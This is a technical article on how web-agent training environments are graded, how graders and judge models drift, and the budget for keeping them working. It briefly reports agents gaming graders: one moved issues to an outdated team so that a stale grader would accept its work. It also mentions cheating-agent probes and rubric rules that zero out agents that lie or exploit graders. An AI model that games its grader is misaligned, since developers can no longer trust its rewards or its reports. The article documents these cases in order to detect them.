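WebArena's original graders check the text of the answer, the final web address or the contents of a page. *WebArena Verified* (El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired graders that didn't match the instructions. It also replaced substring matching, which passes any answer that contains the stored text. If the stored number of orders is "21", for example, an answer of "210" also passes.

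The new graders compare answers by data type. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the agent must report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. Its list of months and counts abbreviates some months ("Jan", "Feb") and spells out others ("March"). Before comparing, the grader converts every month to its full name and every count to a number, so the answer passes. The graders standardize dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates in a similar way. This prevents failures over formatting, but doesn't help if the stored count is wrong.

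The agent must also state whether it retrieved information, changed something or only navigated, and give a status such as success or "not found". An agent that opened the right page but never reported the data could pass the original graders, but it fails the new ones.

ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains how the developers reworded open-ended tasks, which had needed a judge model, so that code can check the answers. For example, a question about the main criticisms of a product became a request for the titles of all its reviews with two stars or fewer. The new task gives practice at finding reviews instead of summarising them. Rewording every open-ended task this way makes the graders stable but narrows the training set.

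For tasks that change data, the paper describes checking backend state, the data on the site's server, but the released software infers these changes from network traffic. Browsers can save all their requests and the replies in a standard file format called HAR. The grader searches this record for a request with the right address, method and fields, and checks the server's reply code. In one example from ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, the grader looks for a request for a sales report from February 1 to 28, 2023, and ignores the session number and the time of the request. A new date picker wouldn't affect this check as long as the browser still sent the same request.

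Saved traffic also lets a developer correct a grader and rescore old rollouts without running the site. Each result includes checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) for the grader's code and the task data, so a developer can tell whether two scores came from the same version. This matters because the benchmark has changed, with its "hard" subset growing from 137 tasks in the paper to 258 in ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026) release.

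Graders that check network traffic depend on details that users never see. An example in ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* checks for an internal address in the shop's administration software, the internal name of a table of orders, and a header that identifies the previous page. An upgrade could change any of these while the visible page stays the same. A success code also doesn't prove that the server stored the right data, because some servers send one even when the page they return shows an error message.

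A traffic grader can also fail correct work if the agent doesn't act through the browser in the usual way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that can create a forum post without sending the browser request that WebArena Verified looks for. Baya's developers used the revised instructions but kept WebArena's original outcome checks for many tasks.

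### How many correct rollouts the original graders failed

WebArena Verified reduced false fails by about 11% on one baseline agent. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how common false fails were with the original graders. Gan, He and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite in four set-ups, scored the runs with those graders, and had people review the failures. In each set-up, 9 to 14 of the failures were actually successes, and correcting them raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The graders had rejected some correct answers because of their format and missed some completed changes.

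Between 8% and 11% of the failure verdicts were therefore wrong, close to the 10.7% that Dong and colleagues found across five benchmarks. The graders failed a larger share of the correct rollouts, 16% to 25%, which is an estimate of *a* in the formula for the reward gap. This estimate assumes that every pass was right, because Gan and colleagues, like Dong and colleagues, reviewed only failures and so could not estimate *b*.

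### One booking, before and after a redesign

Developers who own the site's database can check the stored result directly, as Pandya and colleagues do in Echoverse. When they create a task that asks for information, a program queries the database and saves the result as the reference answer. For a task that changes data, they save the required change instead. If a task does both, the agent has to pass both checks.

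Suppose a task on a lodging site asks the agent to book the Harbour Loft for two guests from March 12 to 15. The booking is invented, but the steps follow Echoverse's method:

1. The training program makes a fresh copy of the database for this rollout.
2. The agent finds the listing, chooses the dates, sets the number of guests and confirms.
3. A tool called `sqldiff` compares the database with an untouched copy and lists the differences. Here it finds one new row:

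```
INSERT INTO bookings (listing, check_in, check_out, guests)
VALUES ('Harbour Loft', '2026-03-12', '2026-03-15', 2);
```

4. A judge model receives the goal, the required change and this list, and returns 1 if the list contains the required change.

Suppose the site's designers replace the calendar with two text fields, rename the "Book" button "Reserve" and remove the confirmation page. A recorded sequence of clicks no longer works, and a grader that searches the page for "Booking confirmed" fails every rollout. But a correct booking still adds the same row to the database, so a grader that checks for that row still passes it.

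A redesign can still make a rollout fail if it breaks a control. For example, if the agent can no longer set the number of guests, the row will contain the wrong number and the grader will fail the rollout. The booking is wrong, but the agent isn't to blame. Changes to the data can also make the reference answers outdated, because those answers come from the old data. Pandya and colleagues regenerate and recheck the database that supplies these answers whenever they change an application's starting data.

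Comparing the database before and after a rollout also keeps the grader from crediting that rollout for changes an earlier one made, such as the leftover subscriptions on the VisualWebArena forum. A rollout that changed nothing would produce an empty list of differences and fail.

### What the final judge sees

A language model makes the final comparison because exact matching would be too strict. If the database contains $287.62 and the page shows $288, either answer should pass. When the task is to find information, the model receives the goal, the reference answer and the agent's answer. It never receives the screenshots, the agent's actions or its account of them, so a confident false claim about a booking can't influence the model. Pandya and colleagues argue that such a narrow comparison makes the model a reliable judge, but they don't report its error rate.

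The judge's instructions are lenient in two ways that matter for training. They allow extra changes, so an agent can star an email while marking it as read and still pass, and an agent that books a second apartment along with the Harbour Loft would pass too. They also accept counts that are slightly off because of how the page displays them. A developer could limit the problem of extra changes with a short piece of code that rejects changes to any table or row the task shouldn't affect.

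### Graders that remember old values

A database grader can still go out of date if it stores a value it should look up. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProofBench*, tested this on copies of four web services, including the project tracker Linear and the messaging service Slack. They had two DeepSeek models write grader programs that could read the data before and after an attempt. They then changed the starting data and reran the same programs with the same instructions.

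One task asks the agent to assign a garden plot, B3, to Rashida and keep the plot's initial status. That status was "Active" in the original data and "Dormant" in the changed data. One grading program had "Active" stored as the expected status, so it rejected agents that correctly left the plot dormant and accepted one that wrongly changed it to active. Another compared the final status with the initial one and judged every result correctly.

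Of the 172 programs that had graded every original result correctly, 163 still did so after the relevant data changed, and changes to unrelated data did not affect any verdicts. The other nine would have passed any test that used only the original data. A developer can find such programs by changing the names, values and lists that a task refers to, then grading one correct and one incorrect result.

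Ning and colleagues also recorded a case where an outdated grader misled an agent during a task. The agent had correctly assigned some issues to the current Backend team, but the grader still checked for the old team and rejected the result. After being told only that its work had not been accepted, the agent moved two of the issues to the old team, and the grader passed them. Reinforcement learning with the same grader would reward that mistake.

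### Code or a judge model

The same study compared programs with a judge model that looked up the data itself. DeepSeek Flash both wrote the programs and acted as the judge. One test, on tasks that involve collections of items, used 36 correct results and 99 that the researchers had deliberately spoilt.

| | Programs | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results accepted | 77.8% | 98.6% |
| Spoilt results accepted | 3.5% | 31.7% |
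| Reward gap | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The programs rejected many correct results, often because they didn't allow for a valid alternative, while the judge missed nearly a third of the faults. On ordinary results from agents, the judge did better than the programs, with a balanced accuracy of 99.0% compared with 92.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected.

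For training, the deliberate faults are probably the more relevant test, because false passes tend to do more lasting damage than false fails. Programs are also faster, taking a median of 0.58 seconds per check compared with 20.69 for the judge. Their main weakness is that they reject valid alternatives. A developer can look for these cases by having a judge model review a sample of the rollouts that a program marked as failed.

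### Dated facts for live websites

On a live site, the developer has no database to query. *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use*, by Yue, describes how Browser Use, the company whose hosted browsers *OpenWebRL* used in its tests, handles this case. The tasks come from anonymised requests by the company's users, and Browser Use works only with tasks it has the right to sell. The company sells such environments, so it has an interest in presenting the method well.

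The grader is a judge model with a rubric, which lists facts and requirements for one task. At first, a judge read one rollout at a time and added what it learned to the rubric. If an agent wrongly reported that a page had seven listings, the judge could record seven as a fact, and later judges would fail agents that gave the right number. More rollouts didn't fix this. On hard tasks, the judges were still editing the rubric 59% of the time in the ninth round.

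Browser Use now writes the final rubric in one process, after collecting many attempts:

1. Nine models attempt the task twice each, which gives 18 rollouts.
2. An agent based on Claude Fable 5 searches these rollouts for possible answers, valid routes and common mistakes.
3. The agent opens the live site, checks every fact it plans to use, and records the date of the check. It marks claims that something appears nowhere on the site separately, because nobody can prove them.
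4. It writes the requirements as separate items, each of which checks one thing. Their weights add up to 100.
5. For each rollout, a judge model marks every item as met, violated or not applicable, and cites the step that contains the evidence. The judge never gives a score.
6. Ordinary code adds up the weights of the items that the agent met. If the judge finds that the agent lied, made up work or exploited the grader, the code sets the score to zero.

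When a rubric has separate items, a developer can see which fact or requirement caused a low score, which a single overall verdict from a judge model doesn't show. If a shop changes its returns policy, the developer can correct the item about returns and leave the rest of the rubric alone.

Browser Use then grades the same saved rollouts repeatedly and looks for rubric items that switch between "met" and "violated". These items are usually ambiguous. The agent that wrote the rubric sees the conflicting verdicts side by side and rewrites the item as a more precise rule, up to three times. After two revisions, the number of switches fell by 84%. In the finished set, fewer than 1% of verdicts switch.

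The company drops a task if its rubric is still unstable after three revisions. It also drops or clarifies tasks that different agents interpret differently, and removes tasks whose answers depend on a future event or on data that changes faster than the company releases new sets. For example, a question about the winner of next month's election would have a wrong reference answer as soon as the result came in. Some tasks about live markets remain, with dates attached to their facts. These checks removed about 20% of the tasks that had rubrics.

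### Consistent verdicts on outdated facts

Regrading saved rollouts shows whether the judge applies a rubric consistently, but not whether the rubric's facts are still true. Suppose the rubric and the saved rollouts both date from June, when a shirt cost $24, and the shop raises the price to $29 in September. The judge passes the June rollouts at every regrading, so the switch rate is zero, but it also fails every new rollout that correctly reports $29.

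Conversely, a vague rubric item, such as whether the agent "compared enough shirts", may make verdicts switch from one grading to the next even when every fact is current. Consistency and accuracy therefore need separate tests. Saved rollouts are enough to test consistency, but testing accuracy requires a new visit to the site. During that visit, the dates in the rubric show which facts have gone longest without a check.

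Yue doesn't report how often the recorded facts become outdated or how often the final scores agree with human graders. A switch rate below 1% is good evidence of clear wording, but a rubric that is clearly worded and wrong would have the same rate.

### The judge model as a dependency

Every method above that uses a judge model depends on a particular version of it. Once OpenAI shuts a model down, the model no longer answers requests through the standard API, so the grader visibly breaks. Using a version with a date in its name doesn't prevent this. OpenAI's 2026 *Deprecation notice* lists several such versions, including a computer-use model from March 2025, for shutdown on July 23, 2026. A developer who reuses an environment after two years may therefore have to choose a new judge.

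*OpenWebRL* and Echoverse's reinforcement learning run both used GPT-4.1 as a judge. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February 2026 but did not change the API at the time (OpenAI, 2026).

Updates are harder to notice because the judge still returns scores. The evidence doesn't support assuming that the newest version grades better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on four sets of judgments. Among Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion brought a reliable improvement. Successive releases of MiniMax's model, from M2 to M2.7, brought none.

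A newer version of a judge model can also be worse. In the essay-scoring experiments of *LLM Judges as Raters*, Claude Sonnet's agreement score (1 is perfect agreement) rose by 0.03 to 0.06 from version 4 to 4.5, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 from 4.5 to 4.6. The study used all its judges through a hosted service, which can change the model a name refers to or the software that runs it. The changes in score could therefore come from new weights, new serving software, or both, and a developer who uses a hosted judge has the same problem telling them apart.

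The judge's instructions are part of its version too. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a silent change in scoring policy by keeping the same model but telling it to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. A developer should store the exact prompt, the model's settings and the rules for choosing screenshots along with the model's name, because a change to any of them can alter the reward for the same rollout.

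### A small judge that the developer can keep

A developer who has the judge's weights can keep using the same version after a provider retires or updates its models. *OpenWebRL*, for example, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts and explanations (distillation). On 500 rollouts outside its training data, the judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that are right with the share of successes it finds, was 92.1%. Agents trained with either judge reached almost the same average score on live sites.

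The small judge also saves money. A typical training run made 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents each. At that price, labelling the 12,500 rollouts used to train the small judge would cost about $160, less than a third of the GPT-4.1 bill for one run. The developer also has to pay for the computing time to train and run the judge, but can reuse the judge for later models.

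These figures measure agreement with GPT-4.1, not with people, and a distilled judge can inherit its teacher's mistakes. The figures also combine false passes with false fails. An agreement of 89.8% and an F1 score of 92.1% could occur with a false-pass rate, relative to GPT-4.1, anywhere from zero to about 25%. A developer who distils a judge should therefore measure false passes and false fails separately, preferably against human verdicts.

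Websites and agents keep changing after the judge's weights are pinned. A later model may make mistakes that were rare or absent in the judge's training data, on pages that look different from those the judge was trained on. The 500 test rollouts came from different stages of *OpenWebRL*'s own training, so the 89.8% agreement doesn't measure how well the judge would grade a new model a year later.

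## Detecting drift, then repairing, re-versioning or retiring tasks

When a developer returns to an environment after a year, a low score can come from a weak model or a stale answer, so new rollouts alone don't show whether the environment still works. Running agents with known results helps distinguish the two. A stored reference solution should pass, an agent that does nothing should fail, and an old model should score about what it scored before. The first two checks take little enough compute to run every month and before each training run. The old model takes more, so running it every few months is more realistic.

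### Replay the reference solutions

To check for drift, a program resets the environment, runs the reference solution and grades the result, which should pass. Buchanan and colleagues automated this for Terminal-Bench with a command, `/oracle`, that rebuilds a task and runs its solution whenever someone proposes a change. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard for packaging agent environments that requires a similar test. Every package must include a few sample tasks and a scripted agent that solves them with a reward of 1.0, so anyone can test the package without a language model. In Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, the solution is optional, but nobody can check a task this way without one.

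One successful replay isn't enough to show that a task still works. A tester at Snorkel AI, a data company that helped check Terminal-Bench, also ran the solutions in parallel and back to back, which exposes failures that a single clean run misses. The replay should use the same machines and network as the training run, because some failures depend on them. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes repairing dependency drift in nine Terminal-Bench tasks, only four of which are among the 12 that Buchanan and colleagues list. The two teams worked at about the same time but on different infrastructure, and the Laguna developers also ran into download limits because they ran so many tasks at once.

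A badly written reference solution can hide a stale answer. Suppose the stored price of the cheapest shirt is $18.50, and the solution submits "$18.50" without checking the page. It will still pass after the shop raises the price to $21. A solution that reads the price from the page will submit $21 and fail, which shows that the stored answer is out of date.

A replay also tests only one path through the software. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a car-rental tool in the AgentDojo benchmark that confirms the end time of a booking without saving it. If an update introduced a fault like this, a replay would find it only if the solution booked a car and the grader checked the end time. All 12 drift cases in Buchanan and colleagues' audit broke the reference solution, but the team detected drift by checking whether that solution still worked, so they could easily have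 missed cases in which it did.

### Run an agent that does nothing

The do-nothing test is useful after updates as well as on new frozen copies, because an update can make a grader start accepting unfinished work or make a reset leave the task already done.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the grader accepted an unchanged database as proof that the agent had refused. A developer can keep such tasks if the grader also requires an explicit refusal with the right reason.

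Doing nothing is only the simplest wrong behaviour to test for. Before accepting a task, Terminal-Bench 3.0 also runs an agent that tries to cheat. To detect drift, it helps to save a few rollouts with known mistakes, such as an invented price or an order for the wrong size, and regrade them after every change to the grader or judge model to check that they all still fail.

### Rerun one old model

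An environment can pass both tests and still become easier or harder. To measure this, the developer stores the weights of one old model locally and runs that model again on the current environment. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% |
| New model | 50% | 61% |

Within either column, the new model leads the old one by only 9 or 10 points, and that lead is the improvement in the agent. The gap between last year's 40% and this year's 61% is 21 points, but 12 of those points come from the environment becoming easier, since the old model gained 12 points without changing. On a live site, nobody can run the new model on the old environment, but the right-hand column is enough to compare the two models fairly.

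Everything else has to stay the same, including the prompt, the agent program, the judge model and the time limit. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one agent program than with another, and most of that gap disappeared when both had much more time. A faster server could therefore raise scores and make the environment look easier.

The choice of old model matters too. Of the 28 tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1, 19 were hard, so the score of a weak model that fails hard tasks in both versions would barely change. Strong models can also differ: with long time limits, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks in the repaired version, while GPT-5.4's result barely changed. If the budget allows, a developer should keep two old models of different strength.

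The average score is too noisy to reveal a few broken tasks. If 2% of tasks go stale, the average falls by at most 2 points, but with 200 tasks and four rollouts each, random variation alone can make two runs differ by up to about 5 points. The developer should also compare individual tasks. A task with a true success rate of 50% has only a 1 in 256 chance of going from four passes to four failures by luck, so that pattern is worth investigating.

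The table applies the three tests to some silent changes in the shirt task.

| Silent change | Reference solution | Do-nothing agent | Old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price rises, and the solution reads it from the page | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it if the model used to pass |
| The price rises, and the solution submits a stored price | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if the model used to pass |
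| The grader starts accepting an empty basket | Misses it | Detects it | May show a higher score |
| The judge starts accepting invented prices | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if the model invents prices |
| A filter breaks, but the solution uses the search box | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if the model uses the filter |
| Some tasks become easier and others harder | Misses it | Misses it | The average may not move, but individual tasks do |

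None of the tests reliably detects a judge that has become too lenient towards plausible inventions, which makes the saved wrong rollouts especially useful.

### Agent, environment, task or grader

Once a test or a training run produces a suspicious failure, the developer has to find its cause. The quickest checks come first:

1. Confirm that the grader ran. A missing verdict is not a failure.
2. Run the reference solution from the same starting state. If it fails, the fault lies outside the agent.
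3. Replay the agent's recorded actions in a clean copy. If they now pass, the original failure probably came from leftover state, a timeout or a grader that didn't run.
4. Grade the saved result again. If the verdict changes, the grader is unstable.
5. Compare the final state with the instruction. If the agent did what the instruction asks, the grader is at fault. If the instruction is ambiguous or asks for something impossible, the task is.
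6. Blame the agent only if none of these checks finds another cause.

Checking that the grader ran on every rollout can make a large difference to measured accuracy. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined two agent programs on customer-service tasks and found that the grader had run in 98% of one program's rollouts but only 51% of the other's. Replaying the second program's recorded actions and grading every rollout raised its accuracy on 41 tasks from 30% to 43%. Most of the gain came from tasks that pass whenever the database is unchanged, so some of it may be undeserved. But accuracy also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that required a change to the database, and the agent had made the required change in all 23 of the newly passing rollouts on those tasks.

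Regrading needs only the saved output and the grader's code. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies it to the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 without running the agents again. It leaves out two tasks because their graders need a graphics processor.

A language model can do much of the sorting. *WorkGenesis* (2026), a system that builds work tasks with rubrics, has a model label each rubric item the agent failed as "Agent", "Rubric" or "Task", or a combination, and cite evidence from the task's files. The model is not allowed to assign "Agent" just because the work looks weak. If "Agent" is the only label, the item stays as it is. Otherwise, the rubric, the instruction or the supporting files are revised.

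Lacoste and colleagues report that models often get the cause wrong. Their standard lets an environment give these models the grader's code, the correct answer or a summary of the hidden state, which the agent in training must never see. Buchanan and colleagues' automated audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that people eventually repaired, along with 15 others. In a separate trial on 34 tasks from other benchmarks, reviewers confirmed 12 of the audit's 14 flags but found that it had missed a wrong reference answer and a grader with random results. These results support using a model to decide which tasks a person should look at first, but not letting it make repairs on its own. Buchanan and colleagues let their agents propose repairs, but only a person can accept them.

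To find faulty tasks, Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for easy tasks that every agent fails, which may be impossible, and for agents that succeed only on hard tasks, which may contain shortcuts.

### What Echoverse repaired

Pandya and colleagues send each failed rollout in Echoverse back to the agents that originally checked the tasks. These agents examine whether the goal is reachable through the interface, whether the data it mentions exists and whether the grader checked the right thing. If the cause is unclear, the developers prefer to repair the environment, because withholding a task from training does less harm than teaching the wrong lesson.

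They also group failures by cause before repairing anything, because one fault can block many tasks. In EchoStay, the lodging site, agents couldn't reliably operate the control for the number of guests, so they left it at its default value and the booking was wrong. A person testing the site might set the number without noticing a problem. Repairing the control raised the share of these bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%.

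| Application | Fault | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoStay | Guest-count control | 48% of affected bookings could be completed | 78% |
| EchoChat | Grader out of step with the data | 34% of tasks could be graded | 99% |
| EchoForum | Page faults and slow loading | 0 of 37 failing tasks solved | 36 of 37 |

Only EchoChat's fault is described as drift. The other two may have been there from the start, but developers would look for them in the same way.

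The developers allow a repair to change the application, the wording or the grader, as long as the agent still has to do the same work. They could have raised EchoStay's pass rate by removing the number of guests from the instructions, but they count such a change as a new fault. Terminal-Bench 2.1 follows a similar principle. Where an instruction and its grader didn't match, Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the grader to accept any correct solution, because adding the grader's unstated requirements to the instruction would reveal part of the solution.

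After two rounds of work on EchoStay, a model trained on its tasks scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%. GPT-5.4, which supplied the recordings the model learned from, scored 50.4%. Pandya and colleagues say nobody can divide the gain among the application, the tasks and the grader, because the three change together. A task enters the collection only if an agent can complete it through the interface, so repairing the guest-count control made new tasks possible, and their reference answers came from the repaired database. Each model was also tested on the tasks of its own version, so the 16.2% and 38.5% scores come from different tests.

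Testing the first model on the repaired version would have shown how much of the 22-point difference came from a change in the test's difficulty and how much from a better model. Pandya and colleagues don't report this fixed-model comparison, and even that wouldn't show which repair had improved the model.

### Version numbers and retirement

Every repair creates a new version, and the developer has to decide what to do with results from the old one. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses a three-part version number for this purpose.

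| Part that increases | Typical change | Old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | New tasks, edited instructions, different tools, data or time limits | Run the agents again |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | A corrected grader or adjusted judge model | Grade the saved outputs again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, a more reliable reference solution, a pinned dependency | Keep them |

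Putting pinned dependencies in the last row is safe only if the pinned version matches the one earlier agents used. If the package had already changed, agents run before and after the pin used different software, and the developer should rerun them.

The scheme also suits training records. After a first-part change, old success rates no longer reliably show which tasks are at the right difficulty. After a second-part change, the developer should regrade saved rollouts before using them as examples to imitate, which is possible only if the outputs still exist. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has saved the files each agent produces and graded them in a separate container, partly so that they can be regraded later.

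Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight no longer distinguished between models, two led models to refuse, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. A task counts as too easy only when every model in the latest generation solves it in all five attempts. For training, that would be a reason to set the task aside rather than delete it, because a smaller model may still learn from it. A task that nobody can repair without weakening its goal should be retired permanently.

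Scores stop being comparable when the agents faced different tasks, tools or limits. Comparing only the tasks that two versions share sometimes helps. But version 4.0 gave every task the same eight-hour limit, so a task may have become easier even if its files didn't change. If only the grader changed, rescoring all the saved outputs with the same grader makes the scores comparable again.

Public hubs for environments handle versions differently. Harbor's users request a task set by name and version number, such as `terminal-bench/terminal-bench@4.0.0`. An older Terminal-Bench list offers the original launch set, a patched copy and a "latest" pre-release. The pre-release is a poor choice for a long training run because its contents can change. The CUBE registry stores a version number for each environment but not its code, which stays on the Python package index. Its entry for *WebArena Verified*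 also gives a development link with no version, so anyone who installs from it gets whatever code is current.

The registry also has a log for repeated runs of reference agents, with the date, infrastructure and software versions. The log is meant to reveal drift, like the fixed-model comparison but with many groups sharing the work, and isn't a leaderboard. However, the registry page for WebArena Verified shows that the log is empty and the stress test has not yet run. The log in the AI Alliance's *SWE-bench Verified* entry is empty too, although the registry marks that environment "Degraded". For now, developers have to keep their own records. Buchanan and colleagues recommend a numbered release with a digest for every task and a public list of changes.

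### A maintenance budget for 1,000 tasks

If a developer has 1,000 tasks on live websites and loses 2% of the remaining tasks each month, 785 are left after a year (1,000 × 0.98¹²) and 616 after two. The 2% is illustrative but plausible, since it amounts to 21.5% a year, towards the upper end of the 5% to 27% that the studies of live tasks imply. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 12 of the 89 tasks had drifted by the time its repaired version appeared about six months later, or 2.4% a month, even though its software images were pinned.

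To keep all 1,000 tasks in use, the developer must replace 20 a month, or 240 a year. New tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each, according to Barber and Denain, and the budget below uses $1,000. For the cost of running the old model, Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists two runs of Terminal-Bench 4.0, at $1,300 and $9,600. If each run made five attempts at all 66 tasks, an attempt cost about $4 in the first and $29 in the second. The budget uses $4 because most web tasks are much shorter.

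| Work | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Replay every reference solution monthly | $0.10 per replay (assumed) | $1,200 |
| Run the do-nothing agent monthly | $0.10 per task (assumed) | $1,200 |
| Rerun the old model every three months | 200 tasks, four rollouts each (assumed), $4 per rollout | $12,800 |
| Investigate suspicious tasks | 40 a month, half an hour each, $80 an hour (all assumed) | $19,200 |
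| Replace lost tasks | 240 tasks at $1,000 | $240,000 |
| Total | | $274,400 |

The checks make up an eighth of the total. The total would be $82,400 at the low end of Barber and Denain's price range and $514,400 at the high end. If we assume that half the lost tasks need only a $200 repair, the average cost per lost task falls to $600 and the total to $178,400.

Skipping the checks would probably cost more than it saves. If the developer trained on all 1,000 tasks after a year, 215 of them would be spoilt. Erdil and colleagues estimated $480 of computing time per task for one run. At that rate, the spoilt tasks would use up to $103,200, three times the yearly cost of the checks, though some would fail early and use less. Spoilt tasks also waste computing time in evaluation. Buchanan and colleagues calculated that, on the tasks Terminal-Bench 2.1 changed, 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts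 had gone into work that the repaired version accepts.

A frozen copy costs more at the start but loses fewer tasks. Kourabi and Patel put a website replica at about $20,000, and Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for complex products. Assume that a copy loses 0.2% of its tasks a month instead of 2% and costs $100 a month to host. For a site with N tasks, the monthly saving is then

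N × 0.018 × $1,000 − $100.

Dividing the price of the copy by this saving gives the time until the copy becomes cheaper than the live site. The calculation leaves out the checks because they cost about the same either way.

| Tasks on the site | $20,000 copy | $300,000 copy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.8 years | 71 years |
| 50 | 2.1 years | 31 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 15 years |
| 300 | 4 months | 4.7 years |

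Whether copying sites saves money depends most on the number of tasks per site. If the 1,000 tasks are spread over 20 sites, copying the sites costs $400,000 and pays for itself in about two years. If every task is on a different site, the copies would cost $20 million, and live tasks are far cheaper.

The result also depends heavily on the loss rate. If only 5% of live tasks expire each year, a $20,000 copy with 100 tasks takes about 13 years, rather than one, to pay for itself. Terminal-Bench's losses show that the assumed 0.2% loss rate for the copy may be too low unless the developer also cuts off internet access. Generated clones cost a few dollars each and would pay for themselves almost at once. But about a quarter of their graders judged results wrongly in the sample that Chae and colleagues checked, so most of the money would go to repairs.

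Keeping a copy up to date can cancel almost all of the saving. A copy with 100 tasks saves $1,700 a month, but rebuilding it every year at the full $20,000 costs $1,667 a month.
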